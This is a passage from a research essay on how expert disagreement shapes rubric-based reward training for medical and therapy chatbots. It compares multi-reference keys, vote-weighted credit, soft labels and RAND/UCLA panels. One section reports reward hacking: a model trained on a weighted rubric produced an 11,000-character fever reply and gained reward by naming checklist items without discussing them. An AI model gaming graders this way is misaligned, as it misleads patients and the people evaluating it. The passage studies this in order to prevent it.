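*TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot toward a rating scale for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The researchers worked with a CBT specialist to list signs of CBT, such as setting an agenda for the session or presenting homework as an experiment. They then looked for signs that were absent from the untrained model's replies and clearly present in the trained model's. The examples they found show that training can teach one school's methods, but nobody from another school graded the chatbot, so they don't show whether it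 became worse by another school's standards.

Experiments with physicians' rubrics combine the judgments of different physicians. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared training on rubrics that physicians had edited with training on rubrics built from general principles, using the same 7,034 questions. Training on the general-principle rubrics worked about as well and sometimes slightly better. Much of what the physicians contributed may therefore have been general, but pooling their edits would hide any individual preferences. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that language models wrote from reference answers, and Zhu and colleagues used criteria that several models had agreed on, so neither study can isolate one expert's view.

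### A rubric that failed to transfer

In the medical-consultation experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of criteria, then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" uses the detailed criteria for each conversation, while "appropriateness" uses the physician-written consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

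| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (criteria rewritten as a few broad requirements) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both physician criteria for that conversation, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

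The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and scored them again to see what the reward encouraged. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Learning one school's medicine is unlikely to explain the model's bad scores under other doctors' criteria. The consensus criteria cover points that physicians agreed on, so the model was failing a standard that the schools share. HealthBench's physicians also wrote the detailed criteria, and the model improved on those. Grouping the training criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. If the medical opinions in those criteria had caused that part of the loss, rearranging them would not have helped.

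*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result but explains it differently. Graders with a rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without one preferred the untrained model, which the paper attributes to rubrics that omit important faults. Both explanations may be partly right, since none of the new reward schemes brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Neither explanation involves a conflict between schools. A model that had learned one school's medicine should still do well on the consensus criteria and lose points mainly on the contested ones.

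The scores come from a language model rather than clinicians. But the loss doesn't depend only on the physicians' criteria, because two models that judged the medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

### From classifiers to language models

We can safely infer from the older experiments that labels carry information about the people who wrote them, that a model can learn this information even if nobody intends it to, and that a test written by the same people can hide the fact that it has.

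The size of the effect is much harder to predict. A classifier trained on 60 ratings learns opinions only from those ratings, whereas a language model is trained on text about many schools of thought before it is trained with a rubric. That earlier training could make a language model less likely to reflect the rubric author's view.

A classifier learns to predict labels, so if its training data include several experts' labels, it can learn that the experts disagree. In *Bayesian approaches for Quantifying Clinicians' Variability in Medical Image Quantification*, Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2022) trained models to outline structures in medical scans. Models trained on a randomly chosen expert's outline each time reproduced the spread of the experts' outlines slightly better than a set of models each trained on one expert's outlines. Training for reward instead favours whichever answer scores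 higher, so it could remove variation that a classifier would preserve.

### Training on one school and grading with the other

A direct test would be to train a model on one school's rubrics and grade it with another's. Psychotherapy is a good field for this because its schools are well established. *PsychEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, covers five schools, including CBT and psychodynamic therapy, plus an approach that combines several.

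Researchers would recruit several therapists from each of two schools and have each therapist independently write rubrics for the same cases. They would first check that therapists agree more within a school than between schools, since otherwise a school has no shared standard for a model to learn. They would then train several copies of the same starting model on school A's rubrics and several on school B's, using the same cases and settings for both.

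Therapists from both schools who did not write the training rubrics should write the test rubrics, using new cases. If the same therapists wrote both sets, a high score could mean that the model had learned one author's habits rather than the school's approach.

Let *S*<sub>AB</sub> be the average score of models trained on school A's rubrics and graded with school B's. The effect of the school is then

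$$D = \frac{(S_{AA} - S_{AB}) + (S_{BB} - S_{BA})}{2}$$

The subtraction cancels any difference in how strict the two schools' rubrics are, and any difference in how well the two kinds of training worked overall. The table shows three invented results for a starting model that scores 50 under both schools' rubrics:

| What training did | *S*<sub>AA</sub> | *S*<sub>AB</sub> | *S*<sub>BA</sub> | *S*<sub>BB</sub> | *D* |
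|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught each model one school's approach | 70 | 40 | 42 | 68 | 28 |
| Improved both models generally | 70 | 66 | 68 | 66 | 1 |
| Taught both models to exploit their rubrics | 35 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 1 |

If researchers trained only on school A's rubrics and graded only with school B's, the score would fall below 50 in both the first case and the last. They need all four scores to tell a one-sided model from one that has simply become worse.

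They should also count how many responses follow each school's approach and how many avoid the choice, since a model can lose points under B's rubrics by following the other school or by avoiding the choice. Therapists from both schools should grade a sample without knowing how each model was trained, in case the grader model favours one approach.

A value of *D* near zero could mean that the models learned no school's approach or that the experiment was too small to detect it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to plant known biases in a grader and observe how they affect training. Researchers could likewise give the grader here a mild preference for one technique, then check whether *D* reflects it.

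## Accepting several expert answers

A developer who expects qualified experts to disagree can write a key that gives credit for more than one answer. The developer can accept any of several reference answers, weight each answer's credit by how many experts chose it, or state which school's approach applies and grade the response by that school's standard. The choice of method greatly affects how a model trained with the key treats a minority school's answers.

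### Matching any one of several references

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem early, because most sentences have many good translations. BLEU, a score that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a program's translation with one or more human translations, called references. It counts how many of the program's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference. It then combines the four match rates into one number and marks down translations that are too short. A word that the program uses twice earns credit twice only if a single reference also uses it twice.

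The word sequences that BLEU matches can come from different references, which does little harm if the references are paraphrases of one another. Suppose the references instead come from the two doctors in the ear-infection case and read "Give an antibiotic today" and "Wait two days before any antibiotic". The response "Give an antibiotic today; wait two days before any antibiotic" contradicts itself but scores 0.77 out of 1. "Hold off on amoxicillin for now" fairly paraphrases the second doctor's advice but scores 0 because it shares no words with either reference. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where such errors partly average out. Even so, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) cites several studies in which BLEU and similar scores correlated poorly with human judgments.

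In visual question answering, a program answers questions about pictures, usually in a word or two. Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) collected answers from ten people for each question and gave a program's answer the credit

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

where *n* is the number of people who gave that answer. If ten doctors split 6, 3 and 1 over a treatment, the first two answers would both earn full credit and the third would earn 0.33. The reward would then give a model no reason to prefer the majority's answer to the second one.

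For rubrics, the equivalent is to score a response separately under each expert's rubric and keep the highest score. Here are the results for the two ear-infection rubrics:

| Response | First doctor's rubric | Second doctor's rubric | Average | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: antibiotic today | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| B: wait before any antibiotic | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Everything else, with no mention of antibiotics | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

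The response that avoids the question beats Response A if the developer averages the two scores, but comes last if the developer uses the higher one. Under the higher score, Responses A and B differ only by the three points for asking about allergies, which both doctors value. A response that recommended both plans would still lose four points under either rubric. If the developer merged the rubrics into one list and dropped the penalties, that contradictory response would earn the points for both plans.

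Keeping the highest score also has a weakness, because it lets the most lenient rubric author set the standard. If one school's rubrics are easier to satisfy, the model will learn to favor that school's answers for reasons unrelated to medicine.

### Too few references and too loose a match

A key can only accept answers that somebody wrote down. Suppose a fifth of a profession belongs to a minority school, and each expert has a 5% chance of making a slip:

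| Experts asked | At least one belongs to the minority school | At least one makes a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Asking more experts collects answers from more schools of thought, but it also collects more mistakes. The rule from visual question answering filters out most mistakes by giving full credit only to answers that at least three people gave. With ten experts, three or more would make a mistake only about 1% of the time, and they would have to make the same mistake for it to get full credit. But the minority school would supply at least three answers only 32% of the time, so its answer would usually miss full credit too.

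Long answers make the shortage of reference answers worse, because experts from the same school of thought can word the same advice in many ways. In grammar correction, even 20 reference corrections per sentence missed about half of the corrections a perfect program would make. Developers therefore usually accept answers that mean roughly the same as a reference, so the score depends on how close in meaning they require an answer to be.

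Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, built a program to decide whether two diagnoses match. It combines the answers of several language models with disease codes and measures of how similar the wording is. The program agreed with medical experts on 98% of 1,469 test pairs, but that figure overstates how well it works. Its other published error rates imply that only about a tenth of the pairs were true matches, so always answering "no match" would have been right about 90% of the time. About one in eleven of the matches it reported was wrong. The researchers also chose some of its components by their performance on the same test pairs.

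Their examples of matches show how a loose standard can reward vagueness. "Arrhythmia" counts as a match for "functional heart rhythm disorders syndrome", so a model could learn that a broad label is safer than a specific one. Pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, also matches interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition. But the standard is sometimes stricter, since acute pancreatitis doesn't match a flare-up of chronic pancreatitis.

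A strict standard can also penalize answers unfairly. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* (2026) reports that answers from ten language models fully matched the reference 56.2% of the time when only contradictions counted against them, and 45.5% when omissions counted too. Most of the omitted details concerned matters such as follow-up that the prompt had not explicitly asked for, and the prompt had limited explanations to 50 words.

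### Credit in proportion to votes

Medical educators have long used a test whose scoring allows for disagreement. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends it for ambiguous situations that other exams handle poorly. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung of a patient with chest pain, then learns that the patient's oxygen level is normal. The examinee rates how the fact changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

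A panel of experts answers the same items, and each option earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular option. A panel of ten might divide like this:

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (less likely) | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 (no change) | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| −2 (much less likely) | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

Partial credit gives the minority's answer a higher score than an ordinary key does, but as a reward it would still push a model toward the majority's answer, as averaged votes do.

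Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, concluded that nobody should recommend this scoring method. One of their objections is that it makes the key logically inconsistent. If half of a panel answered that a fact makes a clot much less likely (−2) and half answered that it makes one much more likely (+2), both answers would earn full credit and "no change" would earn none, though the same fact can't do both.

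They also found that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored differences between panels. Those differences can be large. If 60% of a profession favors one answer to an item, 30% a second and 10% a third, a random panel of ten will give the second answer at least as much credit as the first about 19% of the time.

Lineberry and colleagues' most damaging finding is that the way test designers select items makes answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. When they rescored an earlier exam, they found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Somebody who answered 0 to every item would have outscored most of the people who used the scale as intended. A model trained with this scoring as its reward could easily learn to avoid extreme answers too.

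Supporters can reply that the test measures something ordinary exams miss, which was the original case for it. That is a good reason to repair the scoring, but not to trust the existing scores. Test designers could reduce the midpoint problem by including as many items with extreme majority answers as with neutral ones. Fournier and colleagues describe the link between agreeing with the panel and reasoning well as an inference. The critics wanted better support for it, and Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2014) subtitled their paper *Script concordance tests* "strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence".

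*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) introduced a 750-question version of the test, drawn from ten medical datasets, and compared four language models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the later journal version by McCoy and colleagues tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

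McCoy and colleagues attribute part of the problem to overconfidence, because the models chose extreme answers too often and rarely recognised that a new fact should change nothing. That may be right, but the scoring method penalises both habits even when they are justified. Rescoring the answers with −2 merged with −1 and +2 with +1 would help show how much of the gap comes from reasoning and how much from use of the scale. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

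The work a panel requires can lead developers back to a single key. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, wrote similar questions from 194 real emergency cases. Two physicians scored each step, giving exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that the traditional method needs a large panel, and say they used three physicians because the work is specialised and burdensome.

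Models are scored with a weighted kappa, which penalizes an answer one step from the key a quarter as much as a reversal from +2 to −2. This avoids giving full credit to opposite answers, but it also discards the split between the first two physicians, so a model that agrees with the overruled physician loses credit.

### Soft labels

Scoring by votes can preserve a split if the model has to predict the votes rather than pick an answer. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, distinguish a hard label, which names one answer, from a soft label, which gives each answer a probability. The panel's 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A classifier can learn from these numbers by minimising the cross-entropy loss

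$$L = -\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$$

where *q(y)* is the share of experts who chose answer *y* and *p(y)* is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. The table compares a model that copies the panel with one that is nearly certain of the majority's answer:

| Model's probabilities | Average script concordance credit (higher is better) | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) |
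|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.85 |

The same ten votes therefore favour opposite models, depending on how the developer uses them.

There is some evidence that soft labels improve training. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which image classifiers trained on soft labels performed better on images unlike those in their training data.

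Soft labels suit classifiers, which give a probability for every option. A language model that writes advice produces text instead, so a developer would have to ask it what share of experts would give each answer, then reward it for accuracy. One suitable reward is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between the stated and actual shares. It is highest when the shares match, so the model would gain by reporting the disagreement honestly. This reward covers only the stated percentages, so the advice itself would still need a rubric.

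A soft label also doesn't show how many experts answered. A 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten experts and 5 with a hundred. Gruber and colleagues describe another type of label, a distribution over possible splits, which can record this uncertainty. They note that people are poorly equipped to give labels in this form, and that researchers have studied it less than the other types.

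### Comparing a model with a whole panel

A model's score can also be judged against how much experts disagree with each other. Kopanichuk and colleagues had seven resident physicians read 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor and give three possible diagnoses for each. In half the conversations, a language model played the doctor. The language models under test read the same conversations and also gave three diagnoses for each.

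Their simpler measure, recall, is the share of conversations in which two lists have at least one diagnosis in common. The relative version, which they call RRAD, divides the model's agreement with the experts by the experts' agreement with one another:

$$\mathrm{RRAD} = \frac{(1-H)\,\max R_{AE} + H\,\overline{R_{AE}}}{(1-H)\,\min R_{EE} + H\,\overline{R_{EE}}}$$

*R*<sub>AE</sub> is the model's recall against one expert, *R*<sub>EE</sub> is the recall between two experts, and a bar means an average. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how demanding the comparison is. A companion measure for precision has the same form and uses the share of all nine pairings of diagnoses that match.

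Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of *H*. Suppose that, among three experts, the three pairs agree on 50%, 60% and 70% of cases, and the model agrees with the individual experts on 40%, 50% and 60%. At *H* = 1, the score is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, so the model agrees with the experts less than they agree with one another. At *H* = 0, the score is the model's highest agreement rate divided by the experts' lowest, which is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. At *H* = 0.5, the score is exactly 1.

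Kopanichuk and colleagues read a score above 1 at *H* = 0 as a sign that a model is "worthy of being among the experts". That test gets easier as the panel gets worse, because one careless physician among the seven could lower the minimum across all 21 pairs. The average version is more robust, but a model can exceed 1 on it by always giving the most common opinion. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in their comparison, though not meaningfully ahead of GigaChat-Max and GPT-4o, and two other models failed even the optimistic test.

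The measures help people interpret a score, but they would not change what a model learns. The experts' agreement with one another is the same for every response, so dividing by it rescales all the rewards equally. Allowing three diagnoses matters more for training, because a response that lists both schools' answers can earn full recall whichever school's answers it is scored against.

### Stating the premise

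A question such as "Should this child have an antibiotic today?" has two defensible answers. "What does this clinic's protocol recommend?" may have only one. A premise-tied key uses this difference by naming the guideline, jurisdiction or clinical approach in the task and marking the response by that standard. For the ear infection, a developer could write three versions of the same case:

| The prompt adds | Response that earns full marks |
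|---|---|
| The clinic treats these infections at once | Prescribes a suitable antibiotic |
| The clinic waits two or three days in mild cases | Gives a waiting plan with warning signs |
| Nothing | Explains both options and what might decide between them |

Training on the first two versions leads the model to give almost only one answer to each, but the two answers differ, so the model keeps both schools' views. Graders also benefit, because a doctor who would never wait can still check whether a response follows a protocol that recommends waiting.

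The third version matters because most real users won't name a school. If training includes only the first two, the rewards don't determine how the model answers when a prompt names no school, and it may use whichever approach its earlier training favoured.

A stated premise also doesn't guarantee consistent grading. In *Performance of large language models in urological decision support* (2026), two evaluators judged four models' answers about urinary stones against European Association of Urology guidelines. Their agreement was low before they resolved their differences, with a kappa of only 0.28 to 0.32. This may be partly because nearly all the answers followed the guidelines closely, which tends to lower kappa. But a guideline can also leave room for interpretation, as the sentencing statutes did.

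Premises also go out of date, as the Atlanta court's reading of the computer-fraud statute did. A developer still has to decide which premises should have an answer key, since a model could learn to follow a discredited protocol as closely as a sound one.

This method needs one careful author per school of thought instead of a large panel. At the $29.50 per rubric that Shah and colleagues estimated for clinical notes, two rubrics would cost $59 per task and ten would cost $295. The method works only if the developer already knows what the schools are. It, too, lacks direct evidence from training.

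### Models of individual annotators

The premise an answer depends on can also be the person giving it. Chen, Hong and colleagues trained language models to imitate particular annotators in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026). In one of their two datasets, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41.

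The researchers first checked whether each annotator had a recognisable way of answering. From a single answer and explanation, a classifier identified the annotator about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 answers by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Annotators therefore do have personal habits, but these are hard to detect in small samples. *PRBench* has too few tasks per professional for such a classifier to work well, although pooling authors from one school might help.

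Chen and colleagues then trained a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a shared model) for each annotator. The first stage trained the adapter to reproduce that annotator's answers. The second stage, called cross-annotator preference optimisation, used pairs of answers to the same question and trained the adapter to prefer the target annotator's answer to another annotator's. The method treats the other answer as valid but less typical of the target annotator, rather than as worse.

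Describing an annotator in the prompt, or giving examples of past answers, produced limited and unstable imitation. Training the adapters worked better, and the second stage improved the imitation further. In the sentence dataset, however, both answers in each pair had the same label, so this stage mainly taught the model how a person explains a verdict, not when a cautious psychiatrist would reject a response that a colleague would accept. The annotators also judged everyday language rather than professional cases.

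### Keeping disagreement without keeping mistakes

All these methods depend on developers recording each expert's answer instead of merging the answers straight away. Barbara Plank made an influential case for this in 2022, introducing the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators that are not errors. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile argued in 2023 for "perspectivism", which Gruber and colleagues summarise as the view that collecting several labels samples the range of judgments in a population, and that the usual practice of removing disagreement discards that information.

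Xu and colleagues, who include Plank, go further and value preserving disagreement for its own sake. They recommend choosing annotators who reflect the people a model will serve, and publishing each annotator's ratings, as the makers of one large preference dataset now do. For institutions that need a single decision, they point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions beside it. They accept that this costs more money and takes more computing power.

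Valuing disagreement for its own sake makes sense for politeness or offensive language, because the people who disagree are also the people affected. It makes less sense in medicine, where patients want good treatment rather than a fair sample of doctors' opinions. The practical argument for keeping individual votes applies in both settings, because developers can merge the votes later but can't recover them from the merged label alone.

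Making a definition precise enough for annotators to agree can also distort what it measures. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined violence on television so precisely that their annotators agreed closely, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The main objection is that keeping every label also keeps every mistake. Kraus and Kroll raise this objection to proposals to use all the data from subjective tasks, because annotators get tired and misread instructions on those tasks too. Gruber and colleagues add that the usual way of deciding which disagreements are genuine can be circular. Researchers infer from the disagreement that a task is subjective, and then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

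*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method that assumes each item has one true label per group of annotators. Older methods assume one true label for everyone and treat departures from it as errors. NUTMEG also estimates how often each annotator answers without regard to their group's label, which the researchers call spamming even when it is an innocent mistake. It gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with their own group, but keeps a separate label for a group that consistently disagrees with the majority.

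In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's true labels. Majority voting and four other standard methods recovered fewer of these labels as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older method it most resembles.

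Capturing the views of a smaller minority takes many more labels. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. One reason is that five randomly chosen annotators would include nobody from a 10% minority 59% of the time. Deliberately recruiting experts from each school of thought would be much cheaper than adding more experts at random.

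Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on real ratings from the public, grouping the annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on merged labels or on all the individual ratings. For offensiveness, NUTMEG made no significant difference, and the researchers think the groups may not have differed systematically in how they rated it.

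NUTMEG's central assumption is that members of a group always give the same answer when they are trying. This fits schools of thought imperfectly, because a thoughtful dissenter within a school would look careless. NUTMEG also needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, and a professional label may reveal little about that, since the three psychiatrists disagreed despite their similar training. The researchers suggest grouping annotators by their past answers instead, but they did not test this.

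The method removes mistakes that individuals make separately, but not those that a group shares. If most doctors at one hospital order a test that guidelines advise against, as many did in the New York study, NUTMEG would return "order the test" as that hospital's true label. Developers can't find such an error from the votes alone and need evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of a clinical trial.

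## Consensus panels, adjudication and published guidelines

In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, experts read outside evidence before they vote. The research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the 1980s to find out how many patients were having unnecessary procedures and how many were missing necessary ones. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, explain that trials often don't exist or don't cover the range of patients doctors see. The method therefore uses experts to extend the evidence to those patients, which people writing medical answer keys often have to do too.

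### Rating every patient twice

The organisers first review the research and write a list of imaginary patients, each defined by symptoms, medical history and test results. One entry on a list for heart procedures describes a patient with two diseased arteries, a very positive stress test, a low to moderate risk from surgery, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment.

A panel, often of nine experts, receives the review and the list. Each expert independently rates the procedure for every patient, ignoring cost, on a scale from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the expert can't judge.

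The experts then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each expert sees the whole panel's ratings alongside their own. They discuss the patients they disagreed about and rate the list again, still individually. The moderator doesn't press them to agree.

The procedure is classed as appropriate for that patient if the median of the second ratings is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees, the procedure is classed as uncertain whatever the median. On a panel of nine, disagreement usually means that at least three experts rated the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rated it 7 to 9.

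The table applies these rules to two invented panels and a real one:

| Panel | Ratings | Median | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split panel (invented) | 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 5.7 | Uncertain |
| Swiss back-surgery panel, 1995 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 7.2 | Appropriate |
| Doubtful panel (invented) | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 5.7 | Uncertain |

The split panel's median of 7 looks favourable, but three experts gave low ratings and five gave high ones, so the procedure is uncertain. A majority vote would have approved it, and an answer key based on that vote would have hidden the three objections. The Swiss panel considered surgery for a severely disabled patient with sciatica, a slipped disc and marked muscle weakness. Its median was also 7, but nobody rated the surgery below 5.

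Averaging distinguishes the split panel from the Swiss one, but neither averaging nor the RAND/UCLA verdict distinguishes the split panel from the doubtful one. Those two panels call for different answer keys. If all nine experts think a decision is close, a good response should probably say so, whereas if they form two confident groups, it should explain both views. A developer who borrows this method should therefore keep the ratings as well as the verdict.

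The verdict can also depend on one vote or on the exact definition of disagreement. If the expert who gave a 3 had given a 4, the split panel would have approved the procedure. It would also have approved it under an older, stricter definition of disagreement, which required at least one rating of 1 and at least one of 9.

Small schools of thought are easy to miss. Suppose every member of one school rates a procedure from 1 to 3 and everyone else rates it from 7 to 9. A random panel of nine would register disagreement this often:

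| Share of the profession in the school | Panels that register disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 40% | 74% |
| 50% | 82% |

A school of thought held by a fifth of the profession would be missing from about three-quarters of the answer keys, which is another reason to recruit experts from each school deliberately.

### Several acceptable treatments

The method rates each treatment separately, so more than one can be rated appropriate. A panel on enlarged prostates judged both surgery and one type of drug appropriate for the same man, and another drug inappropriate. An answer key that allows only one correct treatment couldn't record that result.

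Panels can also hold a further round to decide which appropriate treatments are necessary. A treatment is necessary only if it would be improper not to offer it, it has a reasonable chance of helping and its expected benefit is not small. This distinction could help rubric authors, who often have to decide whether an omission should cost a response points. A developer might translate the verdicts like this:

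| Panel's verdict on a treatment | Effect on the rubric |
|---|---|
| Necessary | A response earns points for offering it |
| Appropriate but not necessary | A response can recommend it or another appropriate treatment without losing points |
| Uncertain | A response earns points for explaining the choice, and loses none for a reasoned preference |
| Inappropriate | A response loses points for recommending it |

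Under this scheme, if a panel found both an immediate antibiotic and a short wait appropriate for the ear infection, but neither necessary, the two doctors could not justify rubrics that take four points off each other's plans.

### What discussion changes

Group methods differ in how much the experts talk to one another. RAND developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. Participants don't need to meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. The rounds continue until opinions converge or stop changing much. At the other extreme, the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health continue until the participants agree on a written statement.

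The RAND/UCLA method falls between the two. Fitch and colleagues object to calling it a consensus method because it is meant to detect agreement, not produce it. They see the meeting as a way to separate "real" disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding.

Their examples show how a meeting can improve an answer key without anyone having to give up a considered opinion. In one, panellists realised that a single entry on their list covered both patients with a negative stress test and patients with an inconclusive one. They thought differently about the two groups, so they split the entry and rated each separately. Other panellists discover that an unusual rating was an error. A doctor may also be thinking of local conditions, as when he avoids bypass surgery because the surgeons at his hospital are poor. The moderator then asks him to imagine an average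 patient in an average hospital.

Discussion could also produce agreement because people defer to the most senior or forceful member. Fitch and colleagues note that general practitioners can be reticent at first on a panel of specialists. They advise moderators to draw out quiet members, avoid eye contact with aggressive ones and never ask outliers directly why they differ. The second rating is individual, which also lets a doctor who lost the argument keep an opinion. The inventors of Delphi had feared this bias, but Fitch and colleagues think good leadership can largely control it. However, private voting doesn't prevent a doctor from sincerely adopting a colleague's view because of the colleague's reputation.

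Adjudication, in which experts review a disputed case together and agree on one label, raises the same doubt. When the three pathologists on the American breast-biopsy panel met to resolve their differences, they may have noticed cells that one had overlooked, or two may have deferred to the third. The final diagnosis alone doesn't show which happened.

To test whether discussion improves a panel's answers or mostly produces deference, researchers could give the same disputed cases to several panels, each with a different senior member. Some of the cases should have answers that later tests have confirmed. If discussion improves answers, the panels should converge on the confirmed ones. If members mostly defer, each panel should move toward its own senior member's first opinion. If a dispute is about values, no later test can confirm an answer, but researchers could still check whose opinion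 each panel followed.

Without such an experiment, a developer can still learn something by saving the votes from before the meeting and asking experts why they changed them. If an expert changed a vote after noticing a misread scan, the developer can safely drop the original answer from the key. If the expert found the colleague's argument no better than before but didn't want to prolong the meeting, the original answer probably still deserves credit.

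### Panels compared with trials and with each other

In 1984, a panel of experts rated the reasons for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck. Only one randomised trial existed at the time, and six more appeared over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 of these reasons and contradicted none. Those 44 covered about 30% of the operations surgeons actually performed, so most of the panel's practical advice remained untested. The comparison used the panel's final ratings, so it doesn't show whether discussion improved on the experts' initial ones.

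Separate panels don't always reach the same verdicts. In the main study of this problem, researchers randomly assigned experts to three panels on heart procedures and three on hysterectomy. The heart panels agreed well on which procedures were appropriate and even better on which were necessary. The hysterectomy panels agreed less than they should have, perhaps because the evidence on hysterectomy was much weaker. If so, panels are least dependable when evidence is weak, which is also when a developer needs their help most.

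The choice of panellists also affects ratings in predictable ways. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it most highly, followed by doctors in related specialties and then by primary-care doctors. Single-discipline panels approve more procedures than mixed panels do. Fitch and colleagues recommend mixed panels for this reason, but the choice of how many surgeons to invite can still change which answers a key accepts.

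Panels take a lot of work. A new literature review alone requires at least six months of total effort. But one panel can rate up to about 2,000 kinds of patient, so its ratings could supply answer keys for many prompts about one condition.

A panel that rates a long list of cases can also contradict itself. For example, it might approve a procedure for a patient with a negative stress test and reject it for an otherwise identical patient with a positive one. A Spanish panel on heart procedures met again to consider 90 possible inconsistencies among roughly 2,000 entries. Most were borderline cases in which one or two slightly different ratings would have changed the verdict. If a developer used such verdicts as an answer key, those small differences would decide whether a model gained or lost the full reward.

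### Training on the criteria that experts share

Dropping the disputed criteria and training on the rest takes much less work. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria are the best-known result of such filtering in medicine. *CLR-voyance* instructs a language model to write rubrics using any of 34 similar criteria that apply, or to write new ones. A single rubric can therefore combine criteria based on physicians' agreement with others that aren't.

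Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the part of HealthBench that uses the consensus criteria. They reasoned that criteria on which physicians strongly agree would provide a steady reward, although HealthBench's physicians still often disagreed about whether a response met them. However, instead of using the consensus criteria for the reward, Zhang and colleagues scored the responses with RubricsTree, their own hierarchy of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria.

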